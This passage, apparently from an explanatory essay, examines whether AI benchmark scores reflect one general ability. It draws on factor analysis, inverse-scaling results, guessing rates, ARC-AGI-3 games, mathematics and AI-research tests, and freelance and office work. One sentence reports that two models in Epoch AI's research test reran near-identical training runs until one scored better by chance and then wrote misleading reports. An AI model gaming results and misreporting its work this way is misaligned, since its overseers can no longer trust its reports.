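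Less conventional tests suggest that a single general ability doesn't fully explain the differences between models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in 83 models and found a common factor behind scores in six areas. This factor remained almost as strong after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability, so models that reason equally well still differ consistently in creativity. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks that psychologists use with people. The largest component explained only 39% of the variation in scores. Tests of working memory correlated at just 0.08 in models, compared with 0.32 in people.

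### Whether the factor is an ability

As with *g*, the factor could be a single cause or only a summary of many abilities. Epoch AI calls the first possibility the "deep" world and the second the "contingent" world. In the contingent world, each ability needs separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Similarly, a repair firm could send its staff on a course for every machine each year. They would get better at all five jobs even if nothing they learned about gearboxes helped with lifts.

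Progress over time can produce a strong common factor in this way. If *n* benchmarks all correlate with each other at *r*, then:

share explained by the first component = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

With twelve benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79 between them, the first component explains 81% of the variation, close to what Zhu found. If half the variation in scores on each benchmark came from a model's release date and the other half were unrelated to any other benchmark, any two benchmarks would correlate at 0.5. The first component would then explain 54% of the variation, even though no ability helped with more than one benchmark.

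Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the factor accounted for 59.6% of the variation that benchmarks share, down from 74.5%. The data are compatible with anything from no fall to one twice as large. A single factor still dominated, so release date probably isn't the whole explanation.

Shared training data could explain some of the remaining correlation between scores on different tasks. Most models are trained on much the same web pages, and a larger model can retain more of them, which raises its scores in both history and chemistry. Developers with more money can also buy practice material for more kinds of task. One model could therefore outscore another released in the same month on every task without a single underlying ability causing the difference.

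The results also depend on which benchmarks and models researchers choose. Most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks that are easy to mark, so analyzing them may greatly overstate how similar all tasks are. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, which makes it difficult to place people and models on one scale. *ADELE technical blog* attributes conflicting counts of factors partly to changes in which AI systems researchers test.

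Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, but this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Newer results from robotics point the other way. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems designed for controlling robots, and it improved at robotics tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. That improvement is hard to explain if every ability needs separate work, though related material in its training could have helped.

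### When larger models or longer reasoning did worse

A positive correlation allows exceptions, and researchers have looked for them. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, and published eleven. In one, the model had to end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models were more likely to give the usual ending because they had memorised the saying better.

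Many of these declines reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei et al., 2023) tested still larger models on the same eleven tasks. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell at first and then recovered. The latter pattern fits Ngo's "valley of bad thinking", in which extra ability does harm at first but helps as it increases further.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect from longer reasoning. They asked models how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but added irrelevant details, such as the probability that the apple was a particular variety. Some models did worse the longer they reasoned because they tried to use these details.

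In 2026, more reasoning usually helps AI systems do better, but not always. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on unfamiliar games. When the model could carry only its written notes from move to move, it scored 35% with no extra reasoning, 18% with a little and 63% with the most. When it also kept its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96% at every level of effort. A little reasoning may have lowered the score in the first set-up only because the model lost that reasoning between moves.

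The leading models differ even more in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the figure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and second on the firm's overall index, yet GPT-6.2 Astra guessed five times as often.

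How much wrong guesses matter depends on the scoring. Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100, and one guesses wrong on 59% of the rest while the other guesses wrong on 4%. Both score 60 if there is no penalty for wrong answers, but if each wrong answer subtracts a point, the first scores about 36 and the second about 58.

However, a model that guesses on one test may not guess in other work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's own figures, in which GPT-6.2 Astra passed legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. A single invented citation was enough to fail an assignment, but each task came with the relevant documents, so there was less need to guess.

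### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, tests learning more directly than most benchmarks. Players get short games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. When it appeared in March 2026, the best models could hardly play. ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, while people can solve every game. By November, several models had almost perfect scores. The table gives a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*.

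| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

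Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the first two versions, but Sonnet's score on the third is 28 times as high. The models' ranking changes less between versions than the gaps between their scores do. Among the 19 entries from July to November with scores on both of the later versions, the rank correlation between those versions is about 0.89.

The scores aren't all comparable, because they depend heavily on the set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a similar change.

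GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it can handle unfamiliar problems, at least in games with fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. Developers could also practise on a public set of games, so the rapid rise may partly reflect preparation for this kind of game.

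### Proofs and open-ended research

Some of the most impressive results are in mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes how about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. In October 2026, the company published solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

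A test from the same month had much worse results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training AI, then compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

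Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then wrote misleading reports. Newer models that already knew the human method still couldn't match it, so the difficulty was in carrying out the research as well as in thinking of the idea.

One explanation for the contrast is that a mathematician can check a finished proof with a computer, while an AI researcher needs expensive experiments and good judgment to tell a better training method from a lucky run. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests other possible explanations, such as developers spending more on training for some fields and companies keeping discoveries about AI secret.

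The two results also use different measures of success. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. At that rate, a model would make hundreds of discoveries if given thousands of problems, but would usually fail if given only one. OpenAI's model was also unreleased and probably stronger than the two in Epoch AI's test. A fair comparison would give the same model many problems in both fields.

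### Office work, freelance work and a simulated shop

Epoch AI also tested models on eleven tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the marking criteria on average. Both were near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors to those two, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The benchmarks seem to have been better at predicting which models would do well than how well they would do.

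Freelance work shows the same pattern. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, that clients had already paid professionals to do. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best system completed 2.5% of projects when the test began in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* gives the same models' scores on Artificial Analysis's general index.

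| Model | General index | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 6.3% |

Both measures rank the models in the same order, but Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with an index score only 7% higher. Three models are also too few to prove much, since two unrelated rankings of three would match one time in six. The last two models differ by only five projects out of 240. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would require about 2,600 projects if each model's results were independent. *Can AI agents replace freelancers?* (Yanakiev, 2026) reports that 15.8% was still the top score on 7 September 2026. Fable 5 has since had two successors.

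A stronger model did worse than an older one at running a simulated business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. *Benchmark Update* (2026) reports that Andon Labs, which created the test, ran Claude Mythos 5 on an earlier version in June 2026. Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5, made less money than the older Claude Opus 4.7. A few unlucky orders can affect the result of a simulated year, so this one comparison isn't strong evidence that Mythos 5 is generally weak at business.

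*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from One Useful Thing, describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.2 was asked to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter about planned parks and waterworks. It then read public documents from 201 local governments to write the first issues. The newsletter's success also depends on whether anyone will pay for it, and intelligence may not be what limits its sales.

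Greater capability may make no visible difference on easy tasks. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* judges that Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for long or difficult tasks. A comparison on everyday requests would therefore show a much smaller advantage for Fable 5.2 than one on hard projects.

### Choosing the tasks before the models

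All these results depend on the choice of tasks. As Epoch AI points out, benchmarks tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, and soon lose it once every model succeeds. Developers also train for well-known benchmarks. A fairer test would draw tasks at random from real work before scoring any model.

Researchers could choose workers at random from many occupations, record what they did in a typical week, and draw tasks in proportion to the hours spent on them. They would publish the marking rules in advance and keep the tasks secret. They would test only models released within a few months of each other, so that general progress over time couldn't produce the correlations. Judges would mark the work without knowing which model or person had done it.

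The closest existing test is probably *GDPval*, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built from representative work by professionals in 44 occupations, but it covers only digital work. Brand and Burnham (2026) also point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and largely self-contained. Most jobs also involve finding out what the client wants, getting files from a colleague and noticing when the plan has changed.

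If a common ability explains the benchmark scores, the models that lead on today's indexes should also lead on most of the sampled work, including kinds that no developer had trained for. If the contingent explanation is right, each model should lead only on the kinds of work its developer had paid to improve. The test would also measure the average advantage directly, by weighting each task by the hours people spend on it.
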